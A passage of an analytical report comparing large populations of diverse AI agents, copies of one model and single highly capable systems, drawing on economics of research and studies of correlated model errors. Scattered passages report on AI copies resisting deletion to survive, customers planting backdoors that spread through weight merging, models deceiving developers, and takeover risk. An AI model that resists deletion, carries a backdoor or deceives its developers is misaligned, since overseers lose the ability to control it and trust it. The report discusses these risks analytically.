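Henrich's main example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, its few thousand inhabitants had a much simpler set of tools than the mainlanders. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate fish, but later stopped doing both. Henrich blamed the population's small size and isolation. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied that the simpler tools may have suited the Tasmanians' environment and way of life. Krist Vaesen and colleagues argued more broadly in 2016 that population size does not explain changes in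 the complexity of past cultures. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd found in 2010 that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. We can't settle the question from Tasmania alone, because it differed from the mainland in many ways besides population.

Even if Henrich is right about people, his model gives less support to large populations of AI agents. People need large populations partly because they copy skills badly, whereas a computer copies a model's weights exactly. With *α* at zero, no skill is lost and a population of any size improves. Larger populations still improve faster because they produce more lucky variations, but the rate grows only in proportion to the logarithm of their size, so going from a thousand agents to a million would roughly double it.

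Petter Holme, a network scientist, replied to the *Science* essay in a blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*. He argues that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and suggests that the two may now be about equal. If so, neither people nor agents trained on human knowledge would get much further by talking to one another. He cites falling returns on academic research as a sign that collective intelligence doesn't scale well. He also distrusts analogies with human society, since AI may not continue to resemble it, and promises of breakthroughs from people with a stake in the technology. The three people who wrote the essay all work with Google. Holme admits that nobody yet knows which account is true.

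A simpler problem with the historical argument is that people have never built themselves better brains, as Yudkowsky noted, so we would expect their progress to be social. AI need not follow the same path. Evans and colleagues also describe single models whose reasoning includes debates between different points of view. They take this as evidence that intelligence is social by nature, but it equally suggests that one system might supply much of the variety that would otherwise need a group.

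### Specialised services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, expects AI to take the form of a large collection of services, each doing a limited job such as translating a text, designing a circuit or training another model. Together, he argues, the services could do whatever a superintelligent agent could, including research on AI itself. Good had imagined one machine that designs a better one, but in Drexler's account the same rapid improvement takes place across an industry full of research tools, none of which needs to be a general agent with long-term aims of its own.

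Drexler argues that great ability need not come in one general mind. His argument doesn't require human-level agents, because many of the services he describes would be far better than any person at one job. Since 2019 the leading developers have mostly built general models and used the same weights for thousands of different jobs. Customers still give these models limited tasks, much as Drexler expected. But a service that translates contracts and a service that checks them may now be the same model with different instructions, in which case a gap in the model's knowledge affects both.

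### How to make agents differ

Singer and Garzino Demo describe three ways to give a team of agents real variety. Developers can use randomness, since a language model chooses each token from a range of likely ones and a higher "temperature" setting makes unlikely choices more common. They can vary perspective by telling one copy to reason as an economist and another as a political theorist. Or they can vary "constitution" by using models with different training data or designs.

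Proponents of many diverse agents don't count a "mixture of experts" as a diverse group. In this common design, a single model sends each piece of its input to a few of its internal parts. The parts are trained together towards the same goal, so they share the same blind spots. Proponents also don't think it is enough to ask a model to criticise its own work. If its training data left out a certain chemical interaction, its self-criticism will probably miss that interaction too.

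That objection seems to apply to their own second method. If the same model played an economist and a political theorist, neither would know the missing chemistry. Different instructions can lead copies to try different approaches, which is useful when the model already has the knowledge it needs, but only different training can fill a gap in that knowledge.

Training models differently is also the expensive way to make agents diverse. Singer and Garzino Demo call the costs of diversity in AI teams manageable and often negligible, which is true of changing a temperature or a prompt. But a developer who splits a fixed training budget among five different models will probably get five weaker ones. The extra variety would have to make up for the lost ability, and separate training doesn't guarantee much variety.

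### How often models make the same mistakes

If agents' errors are independent, a large group can be much more accurate than its members. Fifteen models that are each right 80% of the time would produce a correct majority 99.6% of the time. The benefit shrinks quickly if the errors are correlated. When the errors in any two agents' estimates of a quantity have correlation *ρ*, averaging *n* estimates is only as accurate as averaging *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. A thousand agents are then equivalent to about ten independent agents at a correlation of 0.1, and to about two at 0.5.

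*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With three wrong options per question, random choices would agree a third of the time. Two related models from Meta agreed on 97% of their shared errors. Models also agreed more when they had the same developer, the same basic design or a similar size.

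More accurate models also had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs. Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Both findings resemble the Hong–Page claim that the best performers grow similar. They suggest that combining the strongest models from several developers may add less variety than hoped.

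Confidence is not a reliable way to detect these shared errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, with three Claude models on 46 graduate-level science questions. All four models got six of the questions wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to show how common this is.

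Agents can agree on a wrong answer for reasons other than shared training. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) notes that the rate of agreement on wrong answers also depends on how tempting the wrong options are, and a tempting enough option would mislead even people who had never met. The cause makes little difference to a vote among agents, but it matters to a developer who wants to know whether different training would help.

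*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how correlated errors can weaken a majority vote. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, and the study concludes that the group "knows" the answer but cannot pick it out. But if the questions had four options each, the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge, because 15 models guessing at random would include the correct answer 98.7% of the time.

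Questions without answer options are a better test of a group's knowledge, because a lucky guess is much less likely. The project *CO · FAILURE* took difficult science questions, removed the options and kept the 54 that still made sense. The models missed different questions, and at least one model answered each question correctly. An earlier release had reported that all the models missed the same 10 of 79 questions, but most of those 10 turned out to be impossible to answer without the options. The newer result is the best evidence here for combining different models, at least where someone can check the answers. A mathematician can do this with a proof checker, but a manager choosing between business strategies usually can't.

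## The case for many copies under one direction

People who favour many copies under one direction see the copies' similarity as an advantage, even though copies that tend to make the same mistakes are of little use in a vote. They think we don't have to choose between one great mind and many ordinary ones, because many digital minds can act as one.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Amodei introduced his "country of geniuses in a datacenter", whose millions of copies could all work together. *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), an essay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel developed with the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes how such a workforce might operate. Patel imagines a company in which AIs as able as people do every job, including management. He is only 25% sure that the essay roughly describes how such firms will work.

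### Patel's automated firm

A company that wants excellent engineers has to find, hire and train them. If it had one AI as good as Jeff Dean, a celebrated Google programmer, it could run a million copies with the same skills and judgement. It could also afford to train that one AI in every relevant field. Patel would also copy whole teams, so that a group that had worked well together, like the early staff of SpaceX, could start a thousand projects at once.

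Patel expects copying to change management even more. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, can't personally oversee 200,000 employees, so Patel imagines replacing Google's 30,000 middle managers with copies of an "AI Sundar" that all review code, answer customers and negotiate according to one plan. He thinks this would remove the principal-agent problem inside the firm, the difficulty of getting someone who acts for you, and knows more than you, to serve your aims.

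The copies would also pool what they learn. A human chief executive knows the company mainly through filtered reports, but a central "mega-Sundar" would send out specialised copies and absorb their experience. The copies could write summaries for it, pass it the internal numbers a model computes before producing words, or edit its weights directly. Patel predicts "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". In a footnote, though, he suggests AIs may do better to keep sending each other short messages, because compressing a thought forces the sender to work out what matters.

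Once ordinary AI staff are cheap to copy, extra computing may be best used to improve the decisions that guide them all. Patel thinks Google could sensibly spend $100 billion a year on running mega-Sundar, an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. It might simulate how regulators would respond if Google bought eBay, then evaluate a thousand other strategies. With that much computing, mega-Sundar would be closer to a single very capable system than to one manager among thousands. Its simulations would be only as good as its knowledge of how regulators behave, and more computing may not improve that knowledge.

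Cheaper specialist models would do the routine work. They would be made by distillation, or training a smaller model to imitate a larger one. A distilled data-centre operator, for example, would hold information on every component in the building. Patel expects the specialists to differ in their skills but share most general facts, because facts take up little of a model's capacity. A model with 7 billion parameters already holds more knowledge of both physics and plumbing than any non-expert, with less than 1% of the trillion or more parameters that a human-level model might need.

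Patel wrote in 2025 that another copy would cost pennies. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, Patel argues in a 2026 essay that computing may become at least ten times as expensive for a while, as AI systems bid up its price. Copies would then be scarce too, and a firm would have to decide which jobs were worth a copy.

### Companies that can copy themselves

Patel borrows his account of how these firms would improve from the essayist Gwern Branwen. In *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, Gwern explains that evolution needs things that vary, face selection and replicate themselves. Companies vary, and the market selects among them, but they can't replicate. A new division may have none of the qualities that made its parent successful. This would explain why large differences in efficiency between companies persist for years, when we might expect descendants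 of the best one to have taken over. Yudkowsky made a similar argument in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, noting that much of a company's character comes from its senior officers, who can't be copied.

The owner of a company made of software could copy the whole company, including its staff and working habits. The owner could then start a hundred versions with small differences, close the worst and copy the best. Patel considers this the most profound difference between automated and human firms. He also expects automated firms to grow much larger than human ones because they would spend so little on internal communication. In Ronald Coase's theory, that expense is one of the limits on a firm's size.

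Gwern's essay also gives a reason to doubt that one firm would absorb the whole economy. Companies can learn very little from bankruptcy, because it is a single yes-or-no result of millions of decisions. They learn faster from internal measures such as the number of daily users, but those measures can stop tracking what makes the company valuable. The market corrects this slowly, by letting some companies fail. Patel accepts this and expects markets to keep checking automated firms. A firm that absorbed the whole economy would lose that check because it would have no competitors.

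He also admits that the principal-agent problem would return between the shareholders and the AIs running the company. The AIs would know nearly everything about the company, while the shareholders would know as little as they do now, so a perfectly united firm could still fail to serve its owners.

### Copies compared with one larger mind

Patel compares his firm with human companies. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, addresses a question closer to this report's in *AGIs as collectives* (2020). An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities. Ngo compares a group of AGIs, which may be copies of one another, with a single system that can do as much intellectual work as the whole group.

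The single system's parts would probably work together more efficiently, because training shapes them all at once. Ngo suggests that, for the same reason, a hypothetical person with a brain twice the normal size would be much more intelligent than two ordinary people working together. But a group can reorganise itself, for example by changing how its members debate, and people have found it far easier to improve their institutions than their brains. One commenter objects that many of the obstacles to modifying brains don't apply to AI.

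A group may be harder to retrain for a new goal. If a thousand agents succeed or fail together, the trainer can't easily tell which ones caused the result. An agent that starts to learn a useful skill may get in the others' way at first, which makes the group's results worse and teaches the agent to stop trying. Ngo also expects a group to pursue goals less single-mindedly than an equally intelligent single system because its members may have different goals, whereas Patel's firm depends on its members having the same ones.

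### Whether copies keep the same aims

The most detailed plan for keeping copies loyal is in Carl Shulman's *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which predates today's language models and discusses brain emulations that could do almost any mental work a person can. Shulman defines a superorganism as a group of related copies, each willing to sacrifice itself for shared aims. He extended the argument to AI programs in a seminar the same year, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*.

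Emulations willing to be deleted would be very profitable. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, make a fresh copy for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman estimates that this might multiply output severalfold on tasks shorter than about an hour. The owner could also teach thousands of copies by different methods and use the best pupil as the template for the next generation. Copies that cared mainly about their own survival would try to escape this arrangement, so superorganisms would tend to drive them out of a competitive market.

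To check a copy's loyalty, the owner would watch how other copies of the same emulation behaved in staged situations. Experience might still change a copy's values, so each one would work only briefly before the owner replaced it with a fresh copy from the same saved state. Shulman thinks this could solve some very hard coordination problems. Two countries that distrusted each other could send joint teams of copies to look for banned weapons, and reset the inspectors regularly so that they brought no other secrets home. He warns that the same method could be used to staff a permanent dictatorship. A superorganism might also start a war that killed 90% of its members, because it could replace them.

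Today's language models already work in roughly this way. Their weights usually stay fixed during use, so every conversation begins from the same state, and *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* likens the result to amnesia. Resetting keeps the copies alike, which provides Shulman's protection against drift, but it also throws away the experience that Patel's mega-Sundar is supposed to pool, so a firm can't fully have both.

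In a blog post replying to Shulman, *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson doubted that a mind stores its values separately, so that an owner could hold them constant while the rest of the mind adapts to a job. If values change along with skills, finding and correcting the differences could be expensive. He also noted that families and firms share values much more than nations do, and that even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. He suggested that contracts and property rights might achieve most of what Shulman wanted at less cost. For example, an emulation could agree before being copied that each copy's life would end when it could no longer pay for its computing. Hanson granted that copies of one highly trained worker would cooperate a bit more easily.

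A commenter on the post added that copies with the same values will still compete with one another if each copy puts itself first.

Patel has since moved towards the sceptics on this point. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, Patel (2026) expects AI minds to become more varied once they can learn from experience, which he welcomes because he finds a single uniform mind "quite boring". He also says he knows of little research on how to stop a constantly changing model from becoming deceptive, and compares the problem to raising children, who sometimes come back from the world with strange beliefs. These views are hard to reconcile with his earlier claim that a firm staffed by copies would have no principal-agent problem. None of these arguments rests on an experiment that let copies work apart for months and then compared their aims.

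### Pooling what copies learn

Agents today pass on knowledge mostly as text. Pathways AI describes systems that store large collections of notes and insert some of them, often clumsily, when a new task begins. *Prosaic Continual Learning* explains that the instance writing a note has to guess how a later instance will react to it, and that models have tended to bring up notes where they don't belong.

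Patel thinks that notes could never be enough. He imagines a line of beginners who each try the saxophone once and leave written advice for the next, and he doubts that any amount of advice would let a later student play well at the first attempt. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he wrote that AIs had no reliable and efficient way to learn skills particular to one company. In the same essay he relays a suggestion by the researcher Beren Millidge that agents might do jobs and then bring what they learned back to a "hive mind" model, which would train on all of it.

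By August 2026 Patel distinguished between updating one customer's weights and combining many altered sets of weights into one model. He conceded that combining them may be harder and predicted that somebody would solve the problem in time, but he did not say how. Hanson had raised the same difficulty about emulations. Copies that adapt to different jobs may be hard to merge, and the copy that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. O'Neill and Partridge (2026) also argue in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that the cost of continual learning rises as a model becomes more general. They work for Baseten, which runs AI models for other businesses, so they have a commercial interest in specialised models.

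Specialists with their own weights are more expensive to run, because a chip works efficiently when it uses one set of weights for many conversations at once. Patel puts the best number at more than 2,400 conversations for one widely used design. A single user with a personal set of weights might pay over a hundred times as much for the same work. At 2,400 conversations per set, Google's 30,000 AI managers could use only about 12 different sets of weights before efficiency began to fall. Small additions to a shared set of weights would avoid much of this cost, if they could hold what the managers needed to learn.

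Even perfect merging would have diminishing returns. Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal on the job and the next thousand to learn less. He doubts the millionth would often see anything important that the others missed.

### Flaws that every copy shares

Suppose a misleading report would fool 1% of managers. If 30,000 managers who think independently all read it, about 300 will make a bad decision. If the managers are identical copies, there is a 99% chance that none is fooled and a 1% chance that they all are. The average number of bad decisions is the same, but a company that could easily survive 300 of them might not survive 30,000 at once. Randomness in language models' output would make real copies a little less uniform.

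In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of automation, companies automate one workflow at a time and never copy a star employee, but many end up with the same management software. Some researchers in the story worry that an event could trigger errors everywhere, and a few governments support a variety of suppliers as a precaution.

Merging could make the problem worse. If a customer tampers with one copy, the damage stays there unless the copy sends what it has learned back to the central model, which could then spread the damage to every other copy. Patel raises this risk himself and asks how a developer would stop customers from planting a backdoor, a hidden instruction that changes the model's behaviour when something triggers it.

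Shulman would answer that the copies can be tested. One thorough examination covers every copy, whereas no employer could examine 30,000 people so closely. A correction can also spread as easily as a fault. But tests reveal only the flaws that appear in the situations the testers try. Gwern's market check would remove a firm with a serious flaw if its competitors weren't running the same model.

In October 2026 Patel told the economist Tyler Cowen that AIs might soon vastly outnumber people and still be as willing as they are now to falsify evidence and deceive their developers. He called a takeover "very plausible" in that case, according to Hot Air's *How Soon Will AI Dramatically Change the Economy?* (2026). He has also come to think there is less time to fix this. In December 2025 he expected AI to be able to do nearly all knowledge work within a decade or two. In November 2026 he expected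 AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, or possibly months, as quoted in Buntz's *As AI bubble talk grows, Dwarkesh Patel predicts recursive self-improvement*.

### Limits on the returns to intelligence

A perfectly united workforce of geniuses would still have to wait for the rest of the world. Amodei compares intelligence to pilots in an air force, who are no use without planes, and lists five things that may run short or get in the way:

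- The outside world has its own speed, and many experiments have to follow one another.
- Data may be missing. Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Some systems are chaotic, so even a very powerful AI could predict them only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Laws, habits and governments constrain what anyone can do, including through the rules for clinical trials.
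- Physical laws set absolute limits, such as the speed of light.

Amodei expects intelligence to find ways around some of these in time, for example by replacing an animal experiment with one in a dish. He is most optimistic about biology. He thinks roughly one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, accounts for more than half of all progress in the field, and he believes a much larger number of talented researchers could make such discoveries at least ten times as often. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests to him that skill matters more than luck. Biologists also knew of CRISPR, a part of bacterial immune systems, for about 25 years before anyone realised it could edit genes. Because most of these discoveries don't depend on one another, many researchers could pursue them at once.

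If he is right, biology needs both ability and numbers, and copies of a genius would supply both. But scientists who make one great discovery also tend to get more money and better colleagues, so their later successes aren't due to skill alone. The delay over CRISPR might equally mean that too few people were looking.

### Where the three positions disagree

- Number against ability in research: Yudkowsky thinks that adding researchers achieves very little, while Singer and Garzino Demo expect breakthroughs from teams whose members think differently. Patel and Amodei would copy the best researcher, which helps only if the copies don't all try the same thing.
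- The cost of communication: Yudkowsky argues that messages carry too little of the thought behind them, which favours a single mind. Patel expects copies to share thoughts almost without loss. For advocates of diversity, some separation can be useful because it stops a group from settling too early on a wrong answer.
- Local knowledge: Patel believes that a central mind could absorb what every copy learns on the job. Hanson doubts that minds adapted to different jobs can be combined, so he would leave the knowledge where it is and let its holders trade.
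- Leadership: if leading an organisation is mostly a matter of strategic judgement, one very capable mind should do it best. If it mostly requires attention to thousands of people and products, copies have the advantage. If it depends on hearing from people who disagree, a leader whose managers are all copies of itself is badly placed.

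## Numbers against ability in the economics of research

Economists who study long-run growth use a formula, the idea production function, in which much of the disagreement about numbers and ability in research comes down to one number:

d*A*/d*t* = *θ* *S*^*λ* *A*^*φ*

Here *A* is the stock of existing ideas, and d*A*/d*t* is the rate at which it grows. Economists usually infer *A* from how much an economy produces with a given amount of labour and equipment. *S* is the number of researchers, and *θ* is a constant that sets the scale. The exponent *φ* describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. It is positive if old ideas help, as the microscope helped biologists, and negative if people find the easy ideas first and leave the hard ones.

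The exponent *λ* describes how the output of ideas changes when more people search at the same time. If it is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice as many ideas. If it is 0.5, they produce only 41% more, because some of them repeat each other's work, which economists call "stepping on toes". At zero, extra researchers add nothing, as when a thousand identical agents all try the same thing. A value above 1 would mean that researchers help one another more than they duplicate one another's work.

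The formula has no symbol for ability. An economist can count one excellent researcher as several ordinary ones, which puts ability in *S*, or let ability multiply the whole result, which puts it in *θ*. This choice is a technical detail for human researchers, but for AI it can decide whether a few very capable systems or many human-level agents would discover more.

### Population and invention

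In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer set both exponents to 1. Each person in his model has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use an invention once it exists, so technology grows at a rate proportional to the number of people. For most of history, better technology raised the population rather than income per person. Kremer therefore predicted that the population's growth rate would be proportional to its size.

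Estimates going back a million years roughly fit the idea that larger populations grow faster. Two thousand years ago there were about 170 million people, and their number grew by less than 0.1% a year. Around 1960 there were 3 billion, and growth had reached about 2%. It has slowed since then, as richer people have had fewer children.

Kremer also compared places that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa together had the densest population and the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania, and the people of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This order matches the size of each region. But these are only five cases, they differ in crops and animals as well as in population, and the dispute over Henrich's account of Tasmania applies here too.

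Even if Kremer is right, his result supports numbers over ability less than it appears to, because a population ten times as large also has about ten times as many exceptional people. The data would look the same whether everyone contributed a little or one person in a million made every invention.

### Falling research productivity

Kremer's version of the formula fits the modern economy badly. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and colleagues compared research effort with the growth it produced. American research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has slowed somewhat. Growth per researcher has therefore fallen by a factor of 41, halving about every 13 years. Doubling the density of transistors on computer chips every two years now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

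Economists often divide the formula by *A* to get a growth rate, *θ* *S*^*λ* *A*^(−*β*), where *β* is 1 − *φ*. A large *β* means that progress makes further progress much harder. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives Bloom and colleagues' estimate of *β* for the whole economy as 3.1, and a revised figure of 2.4. At 3.1, each time technology doubles, it takes 8.6 times as many researchers to keep growth at the same rate.

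Yudkowsky complained about much the same pattern and blamed institutions. The figures do not show whether he was right. Ideas may be getting harder to find, newcomers may have more to learn before they can contribute, or more researchers may be duplicating each other's work.

We can't separate these causes very well using past growth. Steady growth requires *λ* times the growth rate of *S* to equal *β* times the growth rate of *A*, so the formula fits the same growth equally well if we halve both exponents.

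The choice matters a great deal for predictions, however. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a scenario in which AI research effort matches human effort and then grows fivefold a year for a decade. Effort grows to nearly ten million times its starting level, but technology becomes only about 50 times as advanced, equivalent to more than 300 years of progress at the usual pace. This assumes that *λ* is 1 and *β* is 3.1. If *λ* is 0.5 and *β* is 1.55, technology becomes only about 17 times as advanced, equivalent to a little over 200 years of progress. Either result would transform the world, but both gains are far smaller than the increase in numbers that produced them.

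Bloom and colleagues' measure of research effort also mixes numbers with ability. They divided research spending by the wage of highly educated workers, so a scientist who earns ten times that wage counts as ten researchers.

### Estimates of the loss from duplication

The estimate of 3.1 for *β* assumes that *λ* is 1, meaning no duplication. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) allows any value up to 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might change the economy, uses 0.4 in one calculation about software research and 0.14 in another. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites Whitfill's estimate of 1.40.

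| Value of *λ* | Where it appears | Output of ten times as many researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | *GATE* | 1.4 times as much |
| 0.4 | *GATE* | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | Bloom and colleagues | 10 times as much |
| 1.40 | *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* | 25 times as much |

This range is so wide that the formula can support almost any view of how useful large numbers of agents would be. None of these values comes from a study of AI agents doing research. Copies of one model might duplicate each other's work more than people do because they think alike, or less because their owner can give each one a different task.

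The ratio of *λ* to *β* is easier to estimate, and it matters if AI takes over the research that improves AI. If AI does all of that research, and each software improvement lets the same chips run proportionally more copies, then *S* rises in step with *A*, and growth accelerates if *λ* is greater than *β*. For the whole economy the ratio is about 0.3, so growth would slow. For software, *GATE* uses a ratio of 1.25 and Whitfill's estimates give almost 1.4, so growth would accelerate. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the evidence for software as suggestive but not conclusive.

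If the ratio is above 1, a growing population of copies could produce the intelligence explosion that Good expected from a series of ever better machines, even if no copy becomes smarter. The calculation leaves out shortages of computing power and data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* also concedes it is unclear how to weigh a more capable system against a cheaper one.

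### Spending a fixed budget

An invented example makes that trade explicit. Suppose *n* agents of ability *q* produce *q* × *n*^*λ* in total, and each agent costs *q*^*g* in computing. The exponent *g* measures how quickly ability becomes expensive. If *g* is 1, an agent ten times as able costs ten times as much, and if *g* is 3, it costs a thousand times as much. A budget of *C* pays for *C*/*q*^*g* agents, so their total output is

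*C*^*λ* × *q*^(1 − *gλ*)

Concentrating the budget on more capable agents pays only if *gλ* is below 1. With a budget of 10,000 and *λ* at 0.5, the results are:

| Agents | Number the budget pays for | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Ability 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| Ability 10, with *g* = 1 | 1,000 | About 316 |
| Ability 10, with *g* = 3 | 10 | About 32 |

At this value of *λ*, the dividing line is *g* = 2. If agents never duplicated each other's work, the line would be at 1, and ability would have to be cheap to be worth buying. If *λ* were 0.14, the line would be at about 7, and ability would be worth buying even if it were very expensive. The case for a few very capable agents therefore gets stronger as ordinary agents duplicate more of each other's work. The case for many ordinary agents would get stronger if attempts to make them differ, like those Singer and Garzino Demo propose, succeeded.

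The same rule works without a scale of ability. A stronger agent is worth its price if its relative output exceeds its relative cost raised to the power *λ*. With *λ* at 0.5, a model that costs six times as much per token would need to achieve about 2.4 times as much with each token.

The example depends heavily on where ability enters the formula. It assumes that a mind ten times as able produces ten times as much, without duplicating its own work. If we instead count that mind as ten ordinary researchers, output becomes (*q* × *n*)^*λ*, and concentration increases output only if *g* is below 1, whatever the value of *λ*. The middle row of the table then falls from 316 to 100, no better than the ordinary agents. The first assumption seems more natural, since one mind knows what it has already tried. But a mind that thinks ten times as much about one problem may run short of good ideas.

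Ability is also hard to measure, because "ten times as able" can mean something different for every task. In the earlier example of a 20-step proof, a worker who gets each step right 99% of the time finishes nearly seven times as many proofs as one who is right 90% of the time, and about 860,000 times as many as one who is right half the time. On a task with one step, the best of the three succeeds about twice as often as the worst. If the stronger agent can do something that the weaker one never could, no finite value of *q* describes the difference.

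The example also leaves out the cost of training, which every copy shares, and assumes that all the work is equally hard. Unless *gλ* is exactly 1, the best choice in the example is always one extreme or the other. The owner of a real research programme could buy some of each and send the hard questions to the stronger agents.

### Which questions need a genius

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, study how a manager should divide questions between routine workers and geniuses. They place the questions on a line, with one known answer in the middle. A routine worker guesses from the known answer, and the guess becomes less reliable the further the question lies from it, until it is too unreliable to use. A genius can work out the exact answer to any question, but at a cost that grows with the square of the distance.

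Suppose the line runs half a unit in each direction and routine guesses become worthless at a distance of 0.25. With invented costs for human and AI geniuses, the value of an answer, after subtracting the genius's costs, might look like this:

| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker | Human genius | AI genius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

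If human geniuses are scarce and there are no AI ones, the manager should assign them to questions at a distance of 0.25, just where routine workers stop being useful. On closer questions, a routine worker does nearly as well, and answers to more distant ones cost more to find. When AI geniuses are unlimited in number but somewhat less efficient than human ones, the human geniuses move to the most distant questions, where their advantage is largest. The AI geniuses eventually take all the other questions, leaving none for routine workers.

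That last result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a genius spends almost nothing on an easy question, so using anyone else wouldn't save money. If using an AI genius cost 0.4 in computing on every question, routine workers would keep the questions within about 0.11 of the known answer. When computing is limited, it could be efficient to use both geniuses and routine workers.

The model also treats a genius's answers as temporary, so nobody can build on them. In science, a breakthrough usually becomes a new known answer, and ordinary researchers can then explore the questions around it, so having many researchers would be worth more after each breakthrough than before it. The manager in the model also has to know how far each question lies from existing knowledge, but scientists often discover this only after years of work.

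### When experiments run short

So far, more thinking has always produced at least a little more progress. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (DeBardeleben, 2026) asks what would hold science back if reasoning became abundant. DeBardeleben, who works at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which runs large experimental facilities, lists four things that would remain scarce: good choices about what to study, access to the physical world, checks on the results, and institutions that can take responsibility for decisions.

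In one imagined search for a material that survives extreme conditions, agents propose 10,000 compositions and use simulations to narrow them to 40. The programme chooses six to make, but there is only enough instrument time to test two. If ten times as many agents proposed 100,000 compositions, there would still be only enough instrument time to test two.

Better judgement could help more than extra agents here. Suppose four of the 40 compositions would work. Testing two at random gives a 19% chance of at least one success. A researcher who could narrow the 40 to ten without losing any of the good ones would raise the chance to 67%, with no extra time on the instruments. A large group of ordinary agents might do the same by running more simulations, but only if the simulations are accurate enough to separate good compositions from bad ones.

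DeBardeleben raises an objection to the whole argument, which is that capable agents should also make choosing and checking easier, since both involve reasoning. But reasoning cannot supply a measurement that nobody has made. Agents that reason without new evidence may also run out of new directions. DeBardeleben cites a system built by Pal and colleagues that generated hypotheses over as many as 2,000 rounds. After a few hundred, it was still adding concepts and finding connections among them, but the new concepts took it no further from where it had started.

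Mathematics avoids most of this because a computer can produce an answer and check it. A public table lists the largest known network of each of 126 kinds. DeBardeleben counts 192 new records in roughly the first nine months of 2026, across 80 of those kinds. The count doesn't prove that AI caused the increase.

AI research lies in between. It happens almost entirely on computers, but testing an idea for a better model can take a great deal of computing. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* therefore replaces the number of researchers with a combination of thinking and computing for experiments. The result depends on how easily each can substitute for the other.

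Suppose computing (*K*) and thinking (*L*) both start at 1 and count equally, and only thinking increases. If they substitute fairly well, effective research might be the square root of their product, so a million times as much thinking yields a thousand times as much research. If they substitute poorly, effective research might be 1/(0.5/*K* + 0.5/*L*). Ten times as much thinking then yields 1.8 times as much research, and no amount of thinking can more than double it.

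That formula treats greater ability as a larger quantity of thinking, so better minds hit the same limit as more minds. But a sufficiently good researcher might find an experiment that answers the question with a tenth of the computing.

### The speed-up inside AI companies

AI developers are now testing these ideas in their own research. By mid-August 2026, according to DeBardeleben, OpenAI's researchers were using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday. If an agent workday accomplished as much as a human one, the total effort would be about four times the human effort alone. That would quadruple the pace of research if *λ* were 1 and double it if *λ* were 0.5. But agent workdays measure only time, and nobody knows how much one accomplishes compared with a human workday.

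The most detailed outside study comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data at Anthropic and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of tests had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It found no clear bottleneck that would stop progress in the next year, but it had little confidence in that finding.

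METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training. The agents mostly helped human researchers rather than replacing them. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees estimated in informal polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, partly because an individual's speedup can differ from the company's.

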